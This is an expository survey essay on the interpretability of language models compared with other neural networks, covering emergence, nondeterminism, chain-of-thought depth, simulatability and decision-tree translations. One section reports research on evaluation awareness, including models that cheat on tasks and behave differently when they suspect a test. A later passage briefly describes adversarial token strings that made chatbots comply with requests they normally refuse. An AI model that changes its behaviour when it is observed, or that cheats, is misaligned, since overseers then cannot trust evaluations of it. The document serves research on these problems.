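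The dispute was still open in October 2026, when *Agentic Large Language Models* described the suddenness of the abilities as contested. Part of the dispute is now about the word "emerged", since people can agree on both graphs and still disagree about whether it applies to an ability that jumps on only one of them. Interpretability researchers would have to look inside the models to learn whether a mechanism has changed, because neither graph can show this. A sharp rise in correct answers could come from an old mechanism that has become slightly more reliable, and a smooth curve could hide the replacement of one mechanism by another.

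Abrupt changes also aren't unique to language models. Schaeffer and colleagues produced the same apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a harsh enough metric. Simon and colleagues cite work on sudden changes in small networks, including some that learn arithmetic, though these happen during training and not as the network gets bigger. And small language models lack emergent abilities by definition, so the claim, if true, is about what happens as models grow.

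### Models that register a test

In 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus had interrupted a search task to write that someone might be testing it. Researchers now call this evaluation awareness. It could matter a good deal for interpretation, since people who study a model's behaviour usually assume that it behaves the same way when nobody is studying it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. It measured their performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For each of the three companies that keep their weights private, the newest model did best in its family. The study measured how well models can spot a test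 when asked, but not how often they would consider the question unprompted.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a November 2026 study by Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI, which compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas people usually fear that models will behave better when tested. Performance seems to have depended on what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respect for warnings, compared with 22.8% when it identified the purpose as resistance to malicious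 instructions. The researchers caution that the matching was approximate and that a confusing test case could have caused both the wrong guess and the failure.

Other experiments change the cue directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a prompt that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on this and calls it very tentative. Anthropic has also tried damping the internal signal of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperation with harmful instructions. It adds that suspecting a test may be part of how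 the model recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would arise in real use.

Whether small language models seem able to tell tests from ordinary use depends on whether researchers ask them or read their activations. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to sort transcripts. Models with two billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance, and the best model reached 0.714, against 0.819 for people. A tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07, whereas training to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family of models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the internal signal rose regularly with size, but it left out the Qwen models because their results looked anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With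 Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included them. A simple classifier reading the activations of Qwen 2.5 scored 0.711 at half a billion parameters, 0.792 at three billion and 0.690 at seven billion. In the Gemma 2 family, the score fell with size, from 0.756 to 0.586. So even a very small language model can carry a signal that separates tests from ordinary use, and larger models don't always carry a clearer one.

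Much of that signal may be about format, since benchmark questions tend to have a recognizable one. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, the score of one nine-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Systems without language can also pick up cues like these. In 2011 Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which of twelve photograph collections a picture came from, and it was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Some such systems also act on the cues. The computer scientist Charles Ofria tested self-copying programs in a separate environment and removed any mutants that copied themselves faster. The surviving programs had evolved to stop copying whenever they received inputs typical of the test.

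Evaluation awareness is probably several things, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found an internal signal of it in all six models they studied, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters. In the two models for which they had earlier versions, the signal was present before any training to follow instructions. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs did not express awareness in words, and the signal's strength on a prompt correlated only weakly (always below 0.19) with whether the output mentioned a test. Pushing the activations along the signal's direction did make such mentions more common.

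Of these things, only the guess about what a test measures looks specific to language models. The photograph classifier and the copying programs responded to the test's inputs without anything like a hypothesis about its purpose. Such guesses interfere with interpretation only through the prompt, because recording activations doesn't alter the forward pass and so gives the model nothing to react to. A researcher who uses artificial prompts may therefore explain a mechanism that rarely operates outside the laboratory. More realistic prompts will only partly solve this. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some risks worth testing arise only in high-stakes jobs that models probably don't yet do, so a well-informed model would have reason to suspect a test however well the researchers built it.

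### Complex systems and small mechanisms

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that looking for small mechanisms is the wrong approach. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which consist of huge numbers of parts joined by weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists don't add up the contributions of individual neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity spread over many neurons, which researchers can identify and adjust without knowing the circuits that produce them.

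Their most interesting argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billion times less. They suggest that if such a short explanation captured the model, engineers could presumably have built something far simpler. And if the explanation leaves out rare cases, it fails in the cases that matter most for safety.

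The point about rare cases seems right, at least for anyone who wants to predict a model's behaviour from a summary. The rest is less convincing. A short description doesn't guarantee an efficient system, as the exhaustive chess program shows. An explanation of a whole model also doesn't have to fit in a paragraph. Nobody expects that of biology, and the short explanations that interpretability researchers look for usually cover one behaviour at a time.

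In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) replies to sceptics that biologists study living things despite the difficulty. He expects neural networks to be a good deal easier to understand, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This reply is a little too quick, because nobody designed the mechanisms that training produced. But researchers can change any activation and run the same input again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, and they expect to need research at several levels, comparable to physics, biology and psychology.

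Complex systems can also contain mechanisms. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes how neuroscientists explain the brain through mechanisms at several levels, from the chemistry of synapses up to memory and reasoning. Interpretability researchers already study features and circuits more than single neurons, so the contrast with meteorologists who ignore molecules is partly out of date. But the record so far favours the critics. Potts grants that gains in safety seem to have come mostly from testing behaviour. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, OpenAI noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it through training and instructions. As far as the public knows, it did not use circuit analysis.

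None of this is specific to language. Two of the five lines of research that Hendrycks and Hiscott count as disappointing are about image networks. In one of those, maps meant to show which parts of a picture had influenced a network barely changed when researchers replaced some of its layers with random values. Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that there are no simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls generative AI opaque in a fundamentally different way in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he is comparing it with ordinary software, not with other networks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* says only that language models make a familiar problem worse, through their newer architecture, number of parameters and amount of training text.

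Simon and colleagues report that as language models get better at predicting text, their internal representations become more like those of image networks. If language produced a different kind of network, one would expect the opposite. However, a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues showed that this apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Networks with similar representations also needn't be equally easy to explain.

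### The candidates that remain

No proposed difference passes both checks. Two come closest when stated more narrowly than usual: the range of tasks a prompt can set, and a model's guesses about what a test is for. Nobody seems to have shown either in a network without language. But small language models have little of the first and haven't been shown to have the second, so both may simply result from greater size and more training. They would be evidence for a difference in kind if a network without language, matched to a language model in size and breadth, lacked them.

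## Predicting a network's output from its input

Anyone who has a network's weights can predict its output by running it, whether it is a language model or a classifier of handwritten digits, but they learn nothing about the network by doing so. The useful question is whether someone can predict the output with less computation than the network uses, for example by reading a summary of its behaviour or running a program that takes fewer steps.

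Programs can often predict at least part of a large language model's output. In speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up language models, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one forward pass. In 2023 Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind used this method to make a 70-billion-parameter model write 2 to 2.5 times as fast, which is possible only if the small model guesses many of the tokens correctly. But the small model is another network that nobody can interpret, so its predictions don't explain why the large model produces its output.

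### Randomness and rounding

A language model's reply can be unpredictable because the program picks tokens at random, because the computer rounds numbers differently from one run to the next, or because the person predicting it doesn't know what function the weights compute. Engineers can remove the first two causes, and only the third is a problem for interpretability.

The randomness comes from the program that picks the next token, which is outside the network. This program gives each candidate token a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *z* is the token's score and *T* is a setting called the temperature. Two candidates with scores of 2 and 1 have probabilities of 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the program takes the token with the highest score, which is known as greedy decoding. To keep the variety, one can instead record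 the seed of the random number generator and reuse it to get the same draws. An image classifier would be just as random if a program drew its label from the probabilities instead of taking the most likely one.

On most servers, greedy decoding doesn't always give the same reply to the same prompt, although in theory it should. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a thousand runs of Qwen3-235B at temperature 0, all with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", produced 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

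This happens because computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and they split up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The wording of a reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. When the lab rewrote the operations so that the order no longer depended on batch size, all thousand replies were identical. The fix slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model, requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a widely used program for serving language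 models, now offers the same kind of fix.

Long replies magnify small rounding errors. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of graphics processor type, processor count and batch size. In BF16, a 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups, and the length of its answer to the same question typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both differences disappeared. A model of similar size that doesn't reason at length varied by only 1.71 points and 211 tokens in BF16. The competition has only thirty problems, so nine points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the reasoning model's standard deviation was about one point.

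Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in two 16-bit formats and looked at where the texts split. Repeated runs in the same format were identical to the last bit, but changing the format changed the text for 49–100% of prompts, depending on the model and the task. In the smallest model, the median gap between the top two tokens' scores at the split was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 for similar prompts whose texts agreed. So rounding mostly affects the choice between tokens that the model scores almost equally, and the later text follows from that choice.

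Outputs with different wording often have the same effect. When a three-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote short programs, only 26.2% of them were identical in the two number formats, but 97.6% had the same result when tested. But on school mathematics problems, changing the format changed whether the answer was right for 19% of prompts. To predict the exact text, one therefore has to specify the number format and the order of the additions, which often don't matter for predicting the content. Image classifiers round in the same way, but they usually give their label after one pass, so there is no later text for a rounding error to change.

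### When each output becomes input

With sampling and rounding fixed, a language model is a function *f* from a text to the next token. Given a prompt *x*, the first token is *y*₁ = *f*(*x*), the second is *y*₂ = *f*(*x*, *y*₁), the third is *y*₃ = *f*(*x*, *y*₁, *y*₂), and so on. An image classifier gives only one output. A person who predicts *y*₁ incorrectly then has to predict *y*₂ from a different text than the one the model uses. Someone who could predict the next token 99% of the time, given the correct text so far, would get a whole 100-token reply right only about 37% of the time.

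The loop also lets the model do calculations that don't fit into one pass. Operations can run at the same time unless one needs another's result. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before, and calls this serial depth. The paper allows each operation to combine at most two numbers, so adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair.

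One forward pass of Google's Gemma 3 27B on a text of *n* tokens has a depth of at most 11,322 + 20·log₂ *n*. This bound is 11,662 at the model's maximum text length, and doubling the text adds only 20. The smallest model in the family has one twenty-seventh of the parameters but a bound of 4,490, so the bound rises much more slowly than model size. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) uses a related measure and finds that it has grown slowly across open-weight models in recent years.

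A chain of thought (the intermediate text a model writes before its answer) removes this limit. Each new token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, so later passes can use it. By the same bound, a chain of 1,000 tokens can involve up to about 11.7 million serial steps.

For example, suppose a model is given a list of *n* rearrangements of five cups and has to work out where each cup ends up. People solve this by updating the order after every move. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains why a transformer that has to answer immediately can't solve this problem for lists of every length, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The number of moves grows with the list, but the depth of a forward pass hardly does. The task becomes easy if the model can write one token per move. Five cups have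 only 120 possible orders, so each token can represent the current order, and the next pass needs to look up only that token and the next move.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove a more general result. If the number of intermediate tokens is proportional to the input's length, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed set of states, like the 120 orders of the cups. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. If it grows only as the logarithm of the length, the tokens add little to what transformers can solve.

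A transformer with no limit on its chain of thought can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single transformer of fixed size is enough, because every computable function has a prompt that makes this transformer compute it. No general method could predict, for every prompt, whether this transformer would ever finish, since such a method would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

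These theorems concern idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the numbers grow slowly with the length of the text. To show what transformers can do, they also assume a simplified form of attention, spread equally over some positions and ignoring the rest, and a slightly altered way of rescaling the activations. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision, by contrast, is not Turing complete and can't do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length. Real models also have a maximum text length, so running the model until it stops or runs out of room will always show whether a reply ends. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them, a limit that *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) acknowledges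 for its own results.

Recurrent networks have the same theoretical power. Siegelmann and Sontag proved them Turing complete in 1992, 25 years before the transformer. According to *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), their proof needs unlimited time and numbers of arbitrary precision, because it stores the Turing machine's whole memory in the digits of a few neurons. These assumptions are stronger than Merrill and Sabharwal's. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calculates that the number of digits must grow in proportion to the memory used. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that simple recurrent networks with ordinary precision and a fixed amount of work per symbol can do only what finite automata can.

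Long serial computation requires a loop but not language. A recurrent network that reads sensor data has a loop, so its serial depth grows in proportion to the length of its input, without producing any intermediate text. Language models also don't have to generate text one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a Google model that starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. The bound on its serial depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding ordinary model. This ratio falls to 1.1 if the drafts between revisions count as readable, and the paper gives some evidence that they mostly are.

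For some problems, no shortcut can predict the end of a long chain of thought without going through it. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove, under much the same assumptions as Merrill and Sabharwal, that slightly longer chains can solve more problems. For example, some problem can be solved in about *n*^1.01 steps on inputs of length *n*, but not in any fixed multiple of *n* steps. A Turing machine can't solve it in that few steps either, because a transformer can imitate a Turing machine step for step.

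The proof first establishes that transformers can solve more problems in *t*⁹ steps than in *t* steps. This follows because transformers and Turing machines can imitate each other with a moderate slowdown, and Hartmanis and Stearns showed in 1965 that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. Le and colleagues then pad the inputs with blank symbols, so that the same amount of work counts as fewer steps relative to the input's length. If a slightly longer chain never helped, repeated padding would show that *t*⁹ steps solve no more problems than *t* steps, contradicting the first result.

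This worst-case theorem guarantees that some problems have no shortcut once the inputs are long enough, but those problems may be nothing like what people ask a chatbot. Hartmanis and Stearns proved a similar theorem for ordinary programs, so the lack of a general shortcut can't distinguish language models from other computation.

### Small changes to the input

People usually predict a new case from a similar one they have seen, which works only if similar inputs produce similar outputs. In 2023 Sclar, Choi and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They varied details such as spacing, capital letters and punctuation between the parts of a prompt, leaving its meaning unchanged. The accuracy of Llama-2-13B on a single task differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The effect remained in larger models, in models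 trained to follow instructions, and when prompts included more worked examples.

Image classifiers have a similar, older problem. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph that a classifier had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The new picture looked the same to people, but the classifier labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. They attribute this to tiny changes adding up. If a neuron has *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, moving every input by ε in whichever direction raises the weighted sum increases that sum by ε*mn*. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 numbers. With weights of average size 0.01 and a change of 0.007 per number, the sum rises by about 10.5.

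These two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the worst change from the weights, while the prompt formats were ones an ordinary user might choose. Azulay and Weiss provided a closer comparison for the formats in 2018, when they found that moving a picture by a few pixels could drastically change the output of standard image classifiers. A 2023 attack by Zou and colleagues is the language counterpart of the panda. They calculated strings of odd-looking tokens that made chatbots comply with requests they would normally refuse. Both kinds of network are therefore sensitive to both accidental and deliberate changes.

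There is no common unit for comparing the sensitivity of image models and language models, since no number of pixels equals a missing space. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, also from 2023, may come closest to a direct comparison. The text attacks available at the time often failed against chatbots, but attackers could easily control similar models that accepted images by slightly changing a picture. This is partly because an attacker can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount but can only change a token by replacing it with another. The gap also partly reflected the methods of the time, since Zou and colleagues published a stronger text attack soon afterwards.

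### How well people predict language models

The most direct evidence comes from simulatability studies, in which people try to predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer to it. The volunteers then predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version of the question. If the original question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the changed one might be whether it could outrun a sports car. The volunteers made their predictions first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, and then with it.

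The volunteers predicted the model's output correctly 61.4% of the time without the explanation and 63.4% with it. Each figure is based on 700 predictions, so if these were independent, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the main effect in their results was greater confidence.

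The type of change to the question affected people's accuracy much more than the explanation did. When the change swapped one quantity word for another, such as "all birds" for "some birds", people were right 82% of the time without help. When it reversed an assumption in the original question, they were right only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Many of them had expected the model to give the same answer again.

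Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human volunteers, which is cheaper but seems to measure something different. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the average score of a weaker predictor model by about 30 points and of a stronger one by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that models in this role can bypass the explanation, for instance by answering the question themselves and assuming that another model would agree. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which used GPT-5-mini as the predictor, found that rewriting an explanation in more fluent prose did not necessarily make it more useful.

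In 2018 Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the explanations then available also didn't help people predict the answers of an earlier network, which answered questions about photographs. Practice with feedback on the network's actual answers did help. The network handled some language but was far narrower than GPT-4, so these results suggest that the weakness of explanations doesn't come from the scale of modern language models.

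Another line of research examines whether people can tell where a model will succeed. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations about one question after seeing a right or wrong answer to another. The questions came from 79 tasks. People generalised consistently enough for a program to predict these changes. But more capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences. People who see a model do well on one task can come to trust it on another where it fails.

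Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested models from the GPT, Llama and BLOOM families on addition, word puzzles, geography, science questions and reformatting information (*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Nature, 2024). The models did worse on questions that people found harder, so human judgement was of some use in predicting errors. But at every level of difficulty, the larger, further-trained models made mistakes that people did not reliably catch. These models avoided fewer questions than earlier ones and gave more answers that were wrong but sounded sensible. They were also more consistent when the researchers rephrased a question, although on some tasks their answers still varied with the wording.

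All these results on people's expectations concern models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models would make fewer mistakes on the same questions, but people would not necessarily be better at guessing where the remaining mistakes are. The problem also seems to come largely from the range of tasks a language model can do. Someone who learns that a person can solve equations reasonably assumes that the person can add, and people carry this habit over to language models. A classifier that does only one task gives them less opportunity to make the same error. Nobody seems to have asked the same people to predict the outputs of a language model and an image network of similar size and breadth, as the matching test would require.

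### Averages

A language model's average performance can be predicted without predicting its output on any particular input, much as life insurers can predict how many of their customers will die next year without knowing which ones. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that the average loss on new text falls along a smooth curve as models grow. With enough data and training, it was roughly (8.8 × 10¹³/*N*)^0.076 for a model with *N* parameters, which gives 2.38 for a billion parameters and 1.99 for ten billion. The loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so the typical value of *p* rises from about 9% to 14%.

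These curves are useful for forecasting the performance of models that don't exist yet. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But the curves can't identify which tokens the larger model will predict better, and loss can fall steadily while the share of fully correct answers appears to jump. Du and colleagues point out that two runs of the same model can have similar average accuracy but answer individual questions differently.

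Researchers have measured how error changes with the amount of training data in the same way for language and image networks. In 2017 Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data. In all four areas, error fell as a power law, with an exponent that differed between tasks. Better network designs reduced the error but did not seem to change the exponent. The networks were small by present standards, but in 2020 Henighan and colleagues found similar curves for transformers trained to generate images and video.

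## Translating a network exactly into rules

Anyone who has the weights of a ReLU network can rewrite it as if-then rules that give exactly the same outputs. A ReLU neuron is either off, when it outputs zero, or on, when it outputs its weighted sum unchanged. Once we know which neurons are on, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so it reduces to one linear formula in its inputs. Each possible combination of on and off neurons gives one rule, but there are usually far too many combinations.

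### Two units, four cases

Take a network with inputs *x* and *y* and two ReLU units:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x* − *y*), output = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂.

The first unit is on when *x* + *y* is more than 1, and the second is on when *x* is more than *y*. Substituting the weighted sums, or zero for a unit that is off, gives four rules:

- If *x* + *y* > 1 and *x* > *y*, the output is *x* + 3*y* − 2.
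- If *x* + *y* > 1 and *x* ≤ *y*, the output is 2*x* + 2*y* − 2.
- If *x* + *y* ≤ 1 and *x* > *y*, the output is *y* − *x*.
- If *x* + *y* ≤ 1 and *x* ≤ *y*, the output is 0.

For the inputs 2 and 1, the units output 2 and 1, so the network outputs 3. The first rule gives 2 + 3 − 2, which is also 3. Two units need at most four rules, and sometimes fewer. If one unit turned on when *x* > 1 and the other when *x* > 2, the second would never be on without the first, which leaves three rules.

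On a graph with axes *x* and *y*, each unit has a straight line separating the inputs that turn it on from those that don't. Each region between the lines corresponds to a rule. The *n*th line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the crossings cut it into at most *n* pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. One hundred units therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 regions.

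For one layer of *n* units and *d* inputs, the largest possible number of regions is

C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* units out of *n*. With 100 units and two inputs, this is 1 + 100 + 4,950, or 5,051 again. With ten inputs it is about 19 trillion. With 100 inputs or more, every combination of on and off is possible, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰. A small picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels wide and high, already has 784 inputs.

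In later layers, the condition for a unit to turn on depends on which earlier units are on. Suppose a third unit computes ReLU(output − 1) from the example's output. Under the first rule it turns on when *x* + 3*y* > 3, and under the second when *x* + *y* > 1.5. Under the other two it never turns on, because the output can't be above zero. So only six of the eight on/off combinations of the three units are possible, which gives six rules. Checking the first unit, then the second, then the third gives a decision tree with a linear formula at the end of each branch.

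### The tree of a trained network

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) gives a general method for building these trees and applies it to a tiny network trained to compute *x*² for *x* between −2.5 and 2.5. The network has four ReLU-like units, so its tree has 2⁴ = 16 leaves (ends of branches). Many are unreachable because they require contradictory answers, and only five remain. For example, the output is −3.67*x* − 3.22 when *x* is below −1.16, and 3.47*x* − 2.83 when *x* is above 1. The rules show that the network hasn't learned that *x*² is symmetric around zero, since the boundaries between the five regions aren't. They also show that at *x* = 10 the network would output about 32 instead of 100.

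This works because the network is small. Aytekin points out that 64 units in a first layer would give at least 2⁶⁴ branches before pruning, which he calls intractable. Each rule also gets longer. Each test compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold, so for a digit classifier with 784 inputs, a path past 64 units would involve about 50,000 weights. Nobody could follow even one branch the way people follow an ordinary decision tree, which tests one input at a time.

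Aytekin claims that any network with any activation function is equivalent to a decision tree. For smooth functions this is true only in a weak sense. He treats a smooth curve as having infinitely many straight pieces, so a single unit gives the tree infinitely many branches. He concedes that this "might not be a useful result". GPT-2 and GPT-3 use a smooth function called GELU in their MLPs, so the equivalence holds for them only in this weak sense.

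The paper doesn't cover attention, which multiplies numbers computed from the tokens by weights that are also computed from the tokens. A product like *x*·*y* is curved, so no finite set of linear formulas can reproduce it. Aytekin's treatment of normalisation, which rescales activations, doesn't carry over to transformers either. He assumes that a trained network rescales by fixed amounts, whereas a transformer usually rescales each vector according to its own size or spread. The formulas at the ends of the branches could include the curved parts, but the reader would then still have to make sense of attention.

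Some networks have an exact, finite tree of linear rules, but the usual language models don't. This looks like a difference in kind, though language doesn't cause it. Image transformers also use attention and smooth functions, and a recurrent language model built from ReLU units would have a finite tree if its input length were limited. Engineers can also replace a smooth curve with a few straight pieces, but the translation is then only approximate.

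The number of branches matters less if one ignores those that no data reach. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) run a dataset through the network and build only the branches that at least one example uses. Extrapolating from smaller networks, they estimate that a tree for 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes to build and need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, while an earlier method would take about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. Their program handles only fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer before it.

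The reduced tree has no more leaves than the dataset has examples, but it is guaranteed to match the network only on those examples. A new input may turn on a combination of units that the tree leaves out, and then someone has to go back to the original network for the missing branch. Monke and colleagues say that even the reduced trees are too complex to understand directly, and use them to calculate how strongly each input affects the output. For a network trained to compute the absolute value of a number, this correctly gives −1 below zero and 1 above it. The result is exact for one input and its close neighbours, and it can be found without the tree by running the network once and noting which units are on.

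Translating in the other direction, from trees to networks, shows why the trees are so large. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) converts a complete decision tree into a network with one first-layer neuron for each test, which comes to 1,023 neurons for a tree ten tests deep. But *Locally Constant Networks*, by Jaakkola and Lee, shows that ten neurons are enough for some trees with 1,024 leaves, because the network can use the same neuron on many branches. A tree has to repeat the shared part on every branch, so translating a network exactly into a tree often makes the description longer.

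### Copying the behaviour or describing the computation

In the 1990s, researchers were already trying to extract shorter rules from networks, mostly by giving up exactness. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle surveyed these methods in 1995 and sorted them by how much they use the network's internal structure. Decompositional methods turn each unit into a rule and then combine the rules. For example, a unit with three yes-or-no inputs, weights of 3, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 3.5 turns on when at least two inputs are "yes". Pedagogical methods fit rules to the network's outputs without using its individual units. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches.

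The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996. It grows a decision tree from examples that the network has labeled, including new ones that TREPAN generates when a branch has too little data. A test in the tree can check, for example, whether at least two of three conditions hold, and the user can limit the tree's size. That limit keeps the tree readable, but it also means the tree may disagree with the network on some inputs.

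Recurrent networks needed a different kind of rule because they read sequences. Suppose a network must determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. A finite automaton can do this for strings of any length with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. In 1992 Giles and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on simple languages such as this one and extracted automata from them. They divided each unit's activation range into a few intervals, treated each combination of intervals as a possible state, recorded which symbol led from which state to which, and merged states that behaved alike. Omlin and Giles developed the method further in 1996. Barez and colleagues see a similarity between this work and the current search for circuits in language models.

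As with the trees, the number of combinations grows exponentially. Five units with three intervals each have 243 combinations, but a thousand units with two intervals each have 2¹⁰⁰⁰. In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav avoided dividing up the whole space in advance. Their program proposes an automaton, compares it with a coarse division of the network's states, and refines one or the other when the two disagree on a string. Some of these disagreements exposed mistakes by networks that had scored perfectly on their test data. The automaton was useful in those cases because it was simple enough to show what the network should have been doing.

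Like Blockhead's stored answers, rules can match a network's behaviour without describing how the network computes it. One network can compute the absolute value of *x* as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), with separate units for positive and negative numbers. Another can compute it as 2ReLU(*x*) − *x*, with a single unit and a direct path from the input. The rule "if *x* is negative, output −*x*; otherwise output *x*" is exactly right for both, so nobody can tell from the rule which network they have. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) makes the same distinction between mechanistic interpretability and older methods that only relate inputs to outputs.

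Aytekin's trees fall between the two. They come directly from the weights, but the construction multiplies the layers together so that every test applies to the original input. If an image network first detects wheels and then uses them to recognise both cars and bicycles, its tree contains no wheel detector, only weighted sums of pixels. The translation removes the intermediate steps that a mechanistic explanation would describe. An exact set of rules can therefore match the network's output on every input and still be a worse description of how the network works than the network itself.

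### Questions with no fast general method

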